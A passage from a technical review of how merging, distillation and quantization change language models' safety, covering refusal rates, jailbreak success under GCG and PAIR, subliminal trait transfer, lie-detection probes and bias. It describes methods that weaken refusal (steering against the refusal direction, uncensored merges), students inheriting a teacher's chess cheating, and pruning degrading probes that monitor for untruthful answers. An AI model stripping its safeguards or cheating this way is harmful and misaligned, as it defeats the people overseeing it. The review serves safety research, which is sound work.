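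At λ = 0.6, this lowered the uncensored Qwen2.5-7B merge's attack success rate from 46% to 18% on plain requests, about the original model's level, and from 54% to 36% under GCG. Mathematics accuracy stayed at 80%. On Mistral, the rate on plain requests returned to the original model's 48%, but the rate under GCG fell only from 68% to 66%.

The recovery on plain requests was almost guaranteed, because Ma and colleagues had found the deleted directions using a model made with the same recipe as the uncensored one. About 99% of the uncensored vector lay along those directions, so deleting them left something very close to the original model. The method did much worse on uncensored models from other sources. One, trained with SFT and DPO, had an overlap of only 0.1% with the deleted directions, and its merge complied with 47% of plain requests before the repair and 45% after. Another had an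 overlap of 32%, and its merge's compliance fell from 62% to 42%.

Ma and colleagues report that SafeMERGE and SubSafe-Merge performed about equally well. But they implemented SafeMERGE by deleting the update in layers with a high overlap with the refusal directions. The published version changes layers with a low overlap score and blends in updates from a safety-trained model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well that version works.

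### Merging back towards the pretrained model

Some developers merge an aligned model back toward its pretrained version to undo side effects of alignment. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) found that aligned models are badly overconfident. An even merge of the aligned and pretrained versions of Gemma-3-12B cut the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) on a knowledge test from 0.53 to 0.27 and raised accuracy from 39.8% to 44.1%.

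But it cost safety on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language on which higher scores are better.

| Coefficient on the aligned model | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (aligned model) | 86.4% | 82.8% |
| 0.9 | 58.2% | 58.1% |
| 0.7 | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| 0.5 | 43.3% | 58.5% |
| 0 (pretrained model) | 43.2% | 60.3% |

Moving a tenth of the way back removed about two thirds of Gemma's safety gain and all of Qwen's. The test may exaggerate how abruptly behaviour changed, because Gemma's score stayed at 43.2% or 43.3% for every coefficient from 0 to 0.5, which would happen if the model gave nearly the same answer to every question. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge changed little, and neither test measures refusal.

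Hu and colleagues argue that no merge was less safe than the pretrained model, which is already public. But all nine Qwen merges scored slightly below it on ToxiGen. A developer who would otherwise release the aligned model should compare the merge with that model, not the pretrained one.

### Merging aligned specialists, or aligning after the merge

Developers can also train separate safety and skill models and then merge them. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) compared this with training one model on mixed data. Both approaches started from Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model with no specific safety training. For the merge, one copy was trained only on safety data and another only on general data. For the mixed-data model, 15% of the training data was safety data.

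Compared with the starting model, the table shows how much each approach reduced harmful replies and how often a judge preferred the resulting model's general answers. The researchers merged specialist models trained with either SFT or DPO. SLERP averages two models' weights along an arc instead of a straight line.

| Approach | SFT, harm reduction | SFT, win rate | DPO, harm reduction | DPO, win rate |
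|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed data, no merge | 56.6% | 67.4% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Linear merge | 49.1% | 76.0% | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP | 58.2% | 72.6% | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES | 45.2% | 74.9% | 65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE-TIES | 56.1% | 70.0% | 55.9% | 78.5% |

The merging method mattered here because there were two task vectors to combine. TIES gave the smallest harm reduction with SFT specialists and the largest with DPO specialists, though the DPO version had the lowest win rate. Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that merging works better after DPO than after SFT. On average, the DPO merges were 2.2 points safer than the mixed-data model, while the SFT merges were 4.6 points less safe. Excluding TIES, however, the DPO merges averaged about 0.6 points less safe than mixed data. SLERP was the only method that beat mixed data on both harm reduction and win rate after both SFT and DPO.

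The safety specialists reduced harm by 64.4% with SFT and 68.2% with DPO, so every merge lost some of their safety. More training after the merge could recover it. Cohere trained after merging when it built the 111-billion-parameter model described in *Command A* (2025). It trained six specialists with SFT, one of them for safety, and merged them. It then trained six more from the merged model with preference training or RL, and merged those too. Finally, it "polished" the result with SFT on highly rated answers, then alternating rounds of preference training and RL.

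Cohere added the last stage, polishing, because combining specialists doesn't guarantee that the result matches human preferences. Merging reduced capability only slightly, with scores averaging 1.8% below the specialists'. According to *Command A*, polishing had the biggest effect on the model's ability to respond safely and helpfully. Cohere also found that SFT was more efficient than preference training at making the model safer, but that preference training was crucial for limiting over-refusal.

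This supports doing some alignment after a merge, but it doesn't show whether aligning after merging works better than aligning before, because safety training happened at several stages. Cohere's safety tables also cover only finished models. The final model gave safe replies to 70.4% of prompts designed to elicit harmful content and refused 1.1% of XSTest's safe requests. Without the same scores from before the last stage, polishing, outsiders can't tell how much safety the merges removed or how much polishing restored.

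## Do distilled students inherit their teacher's safety?

Unlike a merged model, which contains some of its parents' weights, a distilled student usually gets only the teacher's outputs on a chosen set of prompts. If those outputs include few refusals, the student has few examples from which to learn to refuse. Several students that refused most harmful requests before distillation became less safe afterward, even though their teachers were aligned and the training answers were harmless.

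### What the student copies

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, describes distillation as minimising

the average over training prompts of d(teacher's signal, student's signal)

where d measures how far apart the two signals are. This puts no constraint on prompts outside the training set, or on signals the developer didn't record. A student can therefore match its teacher's benchmark scores and still refuse different requests.

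The simplest signal a student can train on is the teacher's written answer, but output probabilities contain more information. Suppose a teacher starts its reply to a borderline request with "Sure" 70% of the time and "I can't" 30% of the time. A single written answer would probably begin with "Sure", while the probabilities would also show the 30% chance of a refusal. OpenAI withholds full probabilities for its o1-mini model, for example, so outsiders can copy only the answers.

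In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token, so the student can learn from its own mistakes. Suppose the student begins answering a harmful request with "Sure, here is". Training on refusals written by the teacher wouldn't show the student how to recover, but in on-policy distillation the teacher may give a high probability to switching to a refusal. This depends on the teacher's alignment holding past the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues found that aligned models often keep going after a harmful opening, and a teacher like that could reinforce the mistake.

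Distillation data can lack refusals for two reasons. Most prompts are ordinary tasks, which give the teacher no reason to refuse. When developers include harmful requests, filtering can remove the most useful ones. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park et al., 2026) describes a filter from an earlier method, SafeChain, that samples five answers to each prompt and keeps the prompt only if all five are safe. A prompt that the model answers safely 95% of the time has a 77% chance of being kept, compared with 3% for one it answers safely half the time. The filtered data therefore concentrates on requests the model already handles well.

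### Harmless data can weaken refusal

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters into smaller, already aligned models from the same families. The training data was a public set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions. Half of the loss came from the set's reference answers and half from the teacher's output probabilities. They trained one copy of each student with the chat template (the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's) and another on plain text without it.

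The table gives the share of harmful requests each student complied with. All of these tests used the chat template.

| Student | Test | Before | Plain-text training | Chat-template training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
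| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

No distilled student complied with more than 6% of AdvBench requests, so a developer who used only AdvBench would have missed most of the damage.

The students seem to have lost refusals mostly because they trained further on data that had none, and the teacher probably wasn't the main cause. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, with the chat template and no teacher, raised Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate to 53.2% and Qwen's HarmBench rate to 31.9%, slightly more than distillation did. Only Llama's HarmBench rate was much worse with a teacher (39.8%) than without one (22.5%).

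Budathoki and colleagues suggest distilling on plain text and deploying with the chat template. This makes the student somewhat less useful, and the protection comes partly from testing in a different format from training. When the SORRY-Bench test also left out the chat markers, the plain-text students complied 13 to 21 points more often than the original models in the same test. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave the markers out.

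The researchers also conclude that the student's template matters more than the teacher's, but students may instead have learned less when their format didn't match the teacher's, which fits the results better. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate rose by 2.3 points when only the student used the chat template, by 0.9 when only the teacher did, and by 35.3 when both did.

Chat-template training also changed the refusal direction, reducing its similarity to the original to between 0.53 and 0.75, while plain-text training kept it at 0.97 or above. But the plain-text Llama student's compliance with HarmBench requests rose by 17.6 percentage points, even with a similarity of 0.97. As with Kadadekar's quantized builds, an intact refusal direction is poor evidence that a model still refuses harmful requests as often as before.

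### Distilling a teacher's safe answers

An obvious remedy is to also train the student on the teacher's safe replies to harmful requests. Max Zhang and colleagues tried this by training three aligned students to imitate the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 risky prompts in ten languages. They then tested the students on 3,150 prompts from a different multilingual collection. The teacher itself gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of those prompts.

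| Student | Before | All of o1-mini's answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's increase with the full data could be chance, but the other two increases persisted in repeated runs. The problem also occurred without LoRA, since training all of Gemma's weights gave 19.8%. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

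The style of the answers is the likely cause. A judge classed 57% of them as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which carefully discuss a topic close to a harmful one, such as controversial history or an unsafe role play. A student that imitates boundary answers learns to engage with risky prompts, perhaps without learning where the teacher would stop. Removing the boundary answers made two of the students safer than they had been before distillation. All three still lost 4 to 9 points of mathematics accuracy, and the researchers didn't measure over-refusal, which training only on refusals could easily increase.

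Training a student to match its teacher's output probabilities may not help it inherit the teacher's safety. Max Zhang and colleagues cite an anonymous 2025 study, *To Distill or Not to Distill*, in which this method damaged safety 50% more than training on written answers.

### The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model R1 to train six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared these six with the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models that the paper names as their starting points. They then further trained the distilled models with supervised fine-tuning on about 50,000 examples of safety instructions and step-by-step reasoning. The figures are averages over the six models.

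| Measure | Comparison models | Distilled models | After safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused risky questions | 60.7% | 59.4% | 66.9% |
| Gave responsible replies | 55.6% | 50.7% | 65.9% |
| Gave harmful replies | 5.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Identified risky content correctly | 76.2% | 74.0% | 83.1% |

On average, the distilled models refused slightly less often but also gave fewer harmful replies. The 14B and 32B Qwen pairs were exceptions. Their comparison models gave no harmful replies, while the distilled models gave them 1.3% and 0.9% of the time. The distilled model had a lower rate in the other four pairs, with the largest drop in the 1.5B pair, from 15.8% to 7.1%.

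The baselines are also questionable. DeepSeek lists pretrained models as the starting points for five of the six distilled models. If that is right, these figures mainly compare two ways of post-training and don't measure how much distillation reduced safety.

The later safety training worked well on this test, and coding scores fell by only 0.3 to 4.1 points. The paper's text reports that the training raised refusal by 18.39 points across all seven R1 models, including R1 itself, but its table gives a gain of 8.39.

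Attacks expose much larger weaknesses. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) tested three models distilled from R1 with PAIR, an adaptive attack in which another language model keeps rewriting a request until it succeeds. PAIR succeeded on 64% to 82% of 50 harmful requests, depending on the model. Fine-tuning the 7B Qwen version on 1,000 R1 answers that a safety classifier had labeled safe lowered the attack's success rate on that model only from 66% to 54%.

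The reasoning in those answers contained a pattern the researchers call weak vacillation. R1 rejected the harmful core of a request, such as how to make a bomb, but hesitated over whether to play the character specified in the jailbreak prompt. The classifier let this through because it isn't harmful in itself, so filtering raised its share of the data from 33% to 66%. In a test with 250 examples, removing every other risky pattern didn't help, but removing weak vacillation as well cut attack success from 45% to 21%.

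The researchers then told R1 to refuse immediately, without considering alternatives. Averaged over four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, PAIR attacks succeeded 13% of the time against models trained on these answers, compared with 63% against models trained on R1's default ones. Over-refusal rose from about 2% to 7.5%. Training on short reasoning written by GPT-4o led to a similar PAIR success rate, 13.5%. A student can therefore learn to refuse without a strong reasoner's long deliberations, which can even hinder that learning.

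### Training on the student's own text

Lee and colleagues use no separate teacher in their method, ThinkSafe. They tell the student that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, and keep its answer if a safety classifier accepts it. The student then trains on these answers with the instruction removed, together with its ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

ThinkSafe argues that training a student on its own answers that pass the classifier changes it less than training on a teacher's answers would. If a share α of the student's own answers to a prompt pass, any distribution made up only of passing answers has a KL divergence of at least −ln α from the student. At α = 0.5, the minimum is 0.69. The student's own passing answers reach this minimum, and a teacher's usually exceed it. ThinkSafe's instruction also adds some divergence on harmful prompts. A smaller change should protect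 the student's other abilities, but it doesn't guarantee better refusals.

Training Qwen3-8B on R1's answers with SafeChain raised its rate of harmful replies on StrongREJECT from 4.5% to 39.0%, while ThinkSafe lowered it to 0.3%. But for the 8B R1 distilled model, a small set of carefully selected teacher answers gave a better safety score than ThinkSafe.

Lee and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation on Qwen3-0.6B. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student, given the refusal instruction. The safety score below averages the harmful-reply rates on three tests and the over-refusal rate on XSTest, so lower is better.

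| Method | Safety score | Reasoning accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| RL with GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL penalty on harmless prompts | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.5 |

On-policy distillation clearly improved safety without reducing reasoning ability, but the method with a KL penalty, which needs less compute, did slightly better on safety. Because the teacher was a copy of the student, the experiment shows that a model can learn to use information about harm that it already encodes. It did not test whether a student can learn refusals from a separate, better-aligned teacher.

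### Teachers whose refusals were weakened

A badly aligned teacher can also pass on its faults through harmless data. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened refusal in two teachers by steering their activations against the refusal direction. They then trained an unmodified copy of each model on its teacher's answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts. The table shows compliance with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench.

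| Strength of push | Llama-2-7B teacher | Llama-2-7B student | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Qwen2.5-7B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

König and colleagues divide the student's increase by the teacher's. For Qwen at the strongest push, this gives (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 61%. Llama's student stayed safe until its teacher had almost stopped refusing, and then its increase was 25% to 32% of the teacher's.

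These ratios are rough, since they come from 100 prompts and a single judge. At the strongest push, 19% of the Llama teacher's test replies were incoherent. König and colleagues didn't push any teacher in a random direction for comparison, so text from any disturbed model might have a similar effect. The harmless answers could also differ visibly, for example by containing fewer warnings.

### Subliminal learning

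Cloud and colleagues tested for hidden transfer more directly in 2025. In their main experiment, as described in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a teacher told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them came to prefer owls too. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. The preference passed between models that shared a base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

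*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains why a shared starting point matters. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, which also makes it favour owls. In a model with different internal representations, the same numbers don't correspond to the same direction. When Blank and colleagues undid the student's shift along this direction, more than half of the new preference disappeared.

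Subliminal learning is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights and was strongest with LoRA adapters of intermediate size. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen2.5-7B student named wolves in 50.4% of answers about its favourite animal when the system prompt matched the one in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method isn't public, so these limits may not apply there.

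Under favourable conditions, students can inherit more than simple preferences. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities on number sequences then answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and on none with men's names. In another experiment, students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Transfer could depend heavily on which signal the students copied. When the teacher's hidden skill was predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, students learned part of it from the teacher's probabilities but none from the written tokens alone.

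Two other studies extend the effect to more ordinary training methods. In experiments with GPT-4.1 nano, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that two of five animal preferences transferred strongly through faithful paraphrases. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge's scores could pass its trait to a student in 17 of 48 experimental settings. Both results matter for alignment because developers often use other models to rewrite and score safety data.

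### What this means for aligning the teacher first

Developers who align the teacher first can't rely on hidden transfer to pass on the teacher's refusals to the student. This transfer is partial even under good conditions, and a smaller student usually starts from different weights. They have to train the student explicitly to refuse, using harmful requests paired with clear refusals, along with enough harmless borderline requests to limit over-refusal.

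Aligning the teacher still matters because its faults can pass to the student without a content filter catching them. The risk is greatest when student and teacher share a starting point, as they do in quantization-aware distillation. Developers should therefore test the teacher before it generates any training data. If they find a fault afterwards, they may have to regenerate the data as well as retrain the student.

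There is also some evidence that students pick up a teacher's mistakes more readily than its strengths. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 small vision, audio and language models. Where distillation clearly made students more like their teachers, agreement often rose more on the teacher's wrong predictions than on its right ones. This may partly be because separately trained models already agree on most correct predictions, which leaves less room for agreement to rise. None of the models was a chat model, so the result may not extend to refusal.

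Safety training after distillation improved both the refusals and the responsible replies of the R1 distilled models, with little loss of reasoning ability. This suggests that a developer who aligns the teacher should still plan a shorter round of alignment on the student.

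## What compression does to honesty and bias

Compression can change how truthful a model is and how it treats different groups of people without changing how often it refuses. Models quantized to 4 bits mostly stay truthful about simple facts but become slightly less truthful on harder questions. Removing half the weights reduces truthfulness more. Quantization also changes which answers contain stereotypes. Often some answers gain them while others lose them, so an average can hide the change.

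### Three things called honesty

A model can encode the knowledge that Bhopal is in India, give that answer when asked, and keep giving it when pushed for a different one. All three get called honesty, but they need different tests. To test knowledge, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier meant to separate true statements from false ones using only the model's activations. To test plain honesty, they ask the model questions and check its answers. To test honesty under pressure, they add something that favours a false answer, such as an instruction to lie or a user who insists.

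If rounding has destroyed a fact, the model will get it wrong however well its developer trained it to be honest. More alignment might help if the fact is intact but the model no longer states it.

### Truthfulness after quantization

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, asked seven chat models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to label statements "True" or "False". The statements covered six topics, including cities and chemical symbols. Some contained "not", and others joined two claims with "and" or "or". The researchers compared 16-bit models with 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds and, for five models, with 2-bit builds that replace groups of weights with entries from learned tables called codebooks. The table shows accuracy for three of the models.

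| Model and build | Plain | With "not" | With "and" | With "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 97.2% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 55.9% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 95.1% | 91.8% | 90.4% | 54.6% |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 96.8% | 93.4% | 94.9% | 59.4% |
| 2-bit, one codebook | 85.1% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 48.8% |
| 2-bit, two codebooks | 68.5% | 49.4% | 81.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 96.3% | 93.3% | 91.8% | 58.2% |
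| 4-bit AWQ | 94.1% | 90.4% | 73.7% | 41.6% |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 95.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, original | 98.0% | 97.2% | 96.7% | 90.2% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 97.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 86.3% |
| 2-bit, one codebook | 97.2% | 94.8% | 93.4% | 84.0% |

Most 4-bit builds stayed close to their originals. The exception was Qwen2.5-14B's AWQ build, which lost 18 points on "and" statements, while the GPTQ build of the same model lost nothing. As with refusal, the number of bits alone doesn't determine how a particular build will behave. At 2 bits, one Llama-3.1-8B build scored at about chance on statements with "not". Llama-3.1-70B held up much better, although the older Llama-3-70B lost 23 points on "or" statements at 2 bits.

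TruthfulQA is harder. Its 817 questions, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds, invite answers based on common misconceptions. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a companion study by largely the same team, reports this test on pruned versions of the same original models, so the results fit in one table. The pruning method, Wanda, removed half of each model's weights. "Best answer" is the share of multiple-choice questions where the model gave the best answer the highest probability. For the other two columns, GPT-4o scored the models' written answers.

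| Model and build | Best answer | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 38.6% | 60.1% | 27.5% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 36.5% | 59.6% | 23.3% |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 36.3% | 59.2% | 23.7% |
| 2-bit, one codebook | 31.9% | 59.7% | 44.2% |
| 2-bit, two codebooks | 30.6% | 56.2% | 29.1% |
| Half the weights pruned | 29.2% | 55.1% | 23.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, original | 33.5% | 67.8% | 57.5% |
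| 4-bit AWQ | 33.0% | 64.7% | 55.3% |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 30.9% | 64.4% | 52.8% |
| Half the weights pruned | 24.1% | 60.1% | 50.3% |

The losses from 4-bit quantization are small. On Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ lowered the score in the first column by 2.2 points, or about 18 questions. Pruning lowered both models' scores by 9.4 points.

The written answers are harder to interpret because "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. The one-codebook build of Llama-3.1-8B looks more informative than the original and equally truthful, but it was worse at picking the best answer. The prompt told models to decline unless they were certain, and this build may have followed that instruction less often.

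DoLa, which generates text by contrasting the predictions of different layers, raised the truthful score of both 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B builds by 1.2 points without retraining. It raised the original model's score by 3.9 points, so the gap between the original and the 4-bit builds grew.

### What pruning does to lie detection

A company could use a probe to monitor a model for answers that contradict information it has stored. Fu, Li and colleagues tested whether such probes still work after pruning. They trained new probes on each pruned model's activations and tested them on a topic left out of training. When Wanda removed half the weights, average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 77.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 94.2% to 87.2% on Llama-2-13B and from 92.9% to 84.6% on Mistral-7B. A more robust type of probe also lost accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B, falling from 93.2% to 85.6%.

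But pruning also hurt other abilities. The pruned Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82.5% to 60.5% on a set of yes-or-no reading questions and from 66.5% to 51.9% on a test of whether one sentence implies another, where guessing scores about 50%. A developer would notice losses like these without testing for honesty.

The researchers then tried to protect the layers whose activations best separated true from false statements, mostly in the middle of the network. This alone didn't help (accuracy was 77.5%), apparently because it removed important weights from the early layers. Setting the early layers' pruning rates by a standard measure of outliers raised accuracy to 80.8%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. Adding calibration text based on TruthfulQA also slightly improved scores on that test, but this is weak evidence of greater truthfulness in general because the text came from the test's questions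 and answers.

### Hallucination and confidence

*Secure or Suspect?* (2025) tested whether models invent software package names when they write installation commands, a security risk because an attacker can publish malware under the invented name. Models invented names modestly more often at 8 bits and sharply more often at 4, and smaller 4-bit models became nearly unusable for the task. Rounding to 4 bits may have done so much more damage here because recalling an exact package name is a harder test of memory than judging whether a city is in a country.

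Compression can also make a model's confidence less reliable. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which 4-bit GPTQ lowered models' confidence in correct answers and increased calibration error, mostly on questions where the original model was unsure. Other researchers corrected models' confidence after quantizing them, so at least some of the distortion is systematic.

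### Honesty under pressure

Fu, Long and colleagues put 18 instructions before the true-or-false task. Six told the model to be honest, six were neutral, and six told it to lie, for example by calling it "a dishonest assistant that always lies". The model's answers were stable and mostly accurate under the honest and neutral instructions, but often false under the deceptive ones.

One study concludes that quantization makes models noticeably susceptible to deceptive prompts, but its results don't support this, because the same prompts also made the 16-bit originals give false answers. The test is also a weak measure of dishonesty, because a model that answers wrongly after a user tells it to lie is following instructions, and the user isn't deceived.

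Probes on Llama-3.1-8B and its 4-bit AWQ build distinguished true statements from false ones with close to 100% accuracy in the upper layers, even when the models were told to lie. The 4-bit model, like the original, still represented the truth while it stated falsehoods. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that a simple probe can detect hallucination inside quantized models. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it when it answers.

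Users who want agreement put a more realistic kind of pressure on a model. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) divides sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, into two failures: changing an answer because somebody asserts authority, and not changing it when the evidence changes. Researchers could test an original model and its builds for both, but none of the compression studies discussed here did.

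None of these studies tested deception in agents' work either, such as reporting that code passed a test the agent never ran, or leaving a failed step out of a summary. Fu, Long and colleagues list lies of omission and goal-driven deception over several turns among the things they didn't test. A model's accuracy on one-line statements about cities is poor evidence of whether it would deceive in either of these ways.

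### Losing the willingness to say "unknown"

BBQ, a common test of bias, describes a situation involving people from two groups and asks a question that the description doesn't give enough information to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, put 12,148 such questions to three instruction-tuned models at five levels of precision, sampling five answers to each. Among the questions on which the 16-bit model never chose the stereotype, they counted how many drew at least one stereotyped answer after quantization.

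| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Rise in perplexity, 4-bit | Rise in perplexity, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |

A question that drew no stereotyped answers from the original model can only get worse, so some of these changes would appear even if the researchers had sampled that model again. The 8-bit results, all below 1%, give a rough idea of how many. The 3-bit changes are far larger. Across all of Phi's previously clean questions, 19.5% of the 3-bit answers were stereotyped. Since only 21.1% of those questions were affected, the model must have given stereotyped answers to the affected ones about 92% of the time.

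Across the three models, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% at 16 bits to 63.1% at 3 bits, and the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. Rath and Maliakkal argue that quantization weakens a learned habit of withholding judgment, so the model falls back on associations from pretraining. They also say that perplexity rose by less than 3% at 4 bits, but this is true only of Mistral. A developer would probably notice Phi's 3-bit damage from perplexity alone, but could easily miss Mistral's 4-bit damage.

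### Changes that cancel out

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) found no general drift towards bias in 50 quantized builds of ten models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters), tested on 13 datasets. Average bias scores changed significantly in about 2% of cases at 8 bits and in 9% to 13% at 4 bits, and increases were about as common as decreases. Larger models weren't consistently more stable.

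Even where the average didn't change, 13% to 14% of individual answers changed on BBQ and on a word-association test, and 21% changed in a set of multi-turn conversations. The 21% may be too high because it depends on an automatic judge that often falsely reported changes on two other datasets.

Quantization's effect on bias varied by group. Across the quantized builds of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3%, while those about men rose by 7%. An overall score would combine these into a small change.

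The two studies' BBQ results differ partly because they collected answers differently. Rath and Maliakkal had models reply with a letter, and the original models usually chose "unknown". Hua and colleagues scored the probability of each written-out option, and "unknown" got almost none. Their models' uncertainty on BBQ was typically about 0.63, on a scale where an even split among three options scores 1 and an even split between two scores log 2/log 3, or about 0.63. The models were therefore dividing their probability almost evenly between the two groups, so rounding could easily change an answer in either direction, and the probability of "unknown" was already too low to fall much further.

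### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

Multiple-choice tests can't show what a model writes in open-ended text. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) found that quantization tends to slightly increase stereotypes and unfairness in generated text, especially at low precision, although it can also reduce toxicity.

*QuantiBias*, a July 2026 study by Emilio Ferrara, tests this in eight languages. Its 320 open-ended requests allow a stereotyped answer but don't ask for one. In one case, a 1-bit model wrote in Chinese that children of single parents were more prone to wilful behaviour, while the 4-bit version did not endorse the stereotype. The table shows the main results for Qwen3.6-27B. Claude Sonnet 5 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B judged the same open-ended answers.

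| Build | Bits per weight | Harmful requests refused | Correct on BBQ | Stereotyped answers, Claude | Stereotyped answers, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 97.9% | 97.2% | not measured | not measured |
| 4-bit | 5.24 | 97.8% | 97.0% | 23.8% | 4.2% |
| 2-bit | 2.79 | 98.4% | 97.4% | 26.7% | 5.3% |
| 1-bit | 1.13 | 97.7% | 96.8% | 26.6% | 7.8% |

Claude judged that about a quarter of the open-ended answers contained a stereotype, even though the model did very well on refusal and BBQ. But Ferrara didn't run the open-ended test on the 16-bit original, which might produce just as many, so these figures can't support the abstract's claim that increased bias is the main side effect of quantization. The scores Claude gave barely changed between 4 bits and 1, and in a smaller test of five other models, no change between 8 and 2 bits was distinguishable from chance.

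The best evidence of an increase comes from a second set of about 960 open-ended prompts, where Claude's rate for Qwen3.6-27B rose from 13.5% at 4 bits to 23.0% at 2 bits. This comparison also lacks a 16-bit baseline.

In the Qwen judge's scores, having the model reason before answering roughly halved the rate on Qwen3.6-27B but had no effect on Gemma-4-31B at 4 bits. Language may also matter. In Claude's scores, stereotypes became more common at lower precision in Russian, Japanese and Chinese but not in English or German. Al Hakim and colleagues, who proposed critical weight protection, also found that quantization changed scores on a question-answering test of bias less in English than in other languages. An English-only audit could therefore understate the problem.

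### Why refusal tests miss these changes

Passing refusal tests doesn't guarantee that a model is unbiased, just as good text quality didn't guarantee refusal in Kadadekar's builds. A request for advice about a badly behaved pupil contains nothing to refuse, but a model that passes every refusal test can still answer it by blaming the pupil's single mother.

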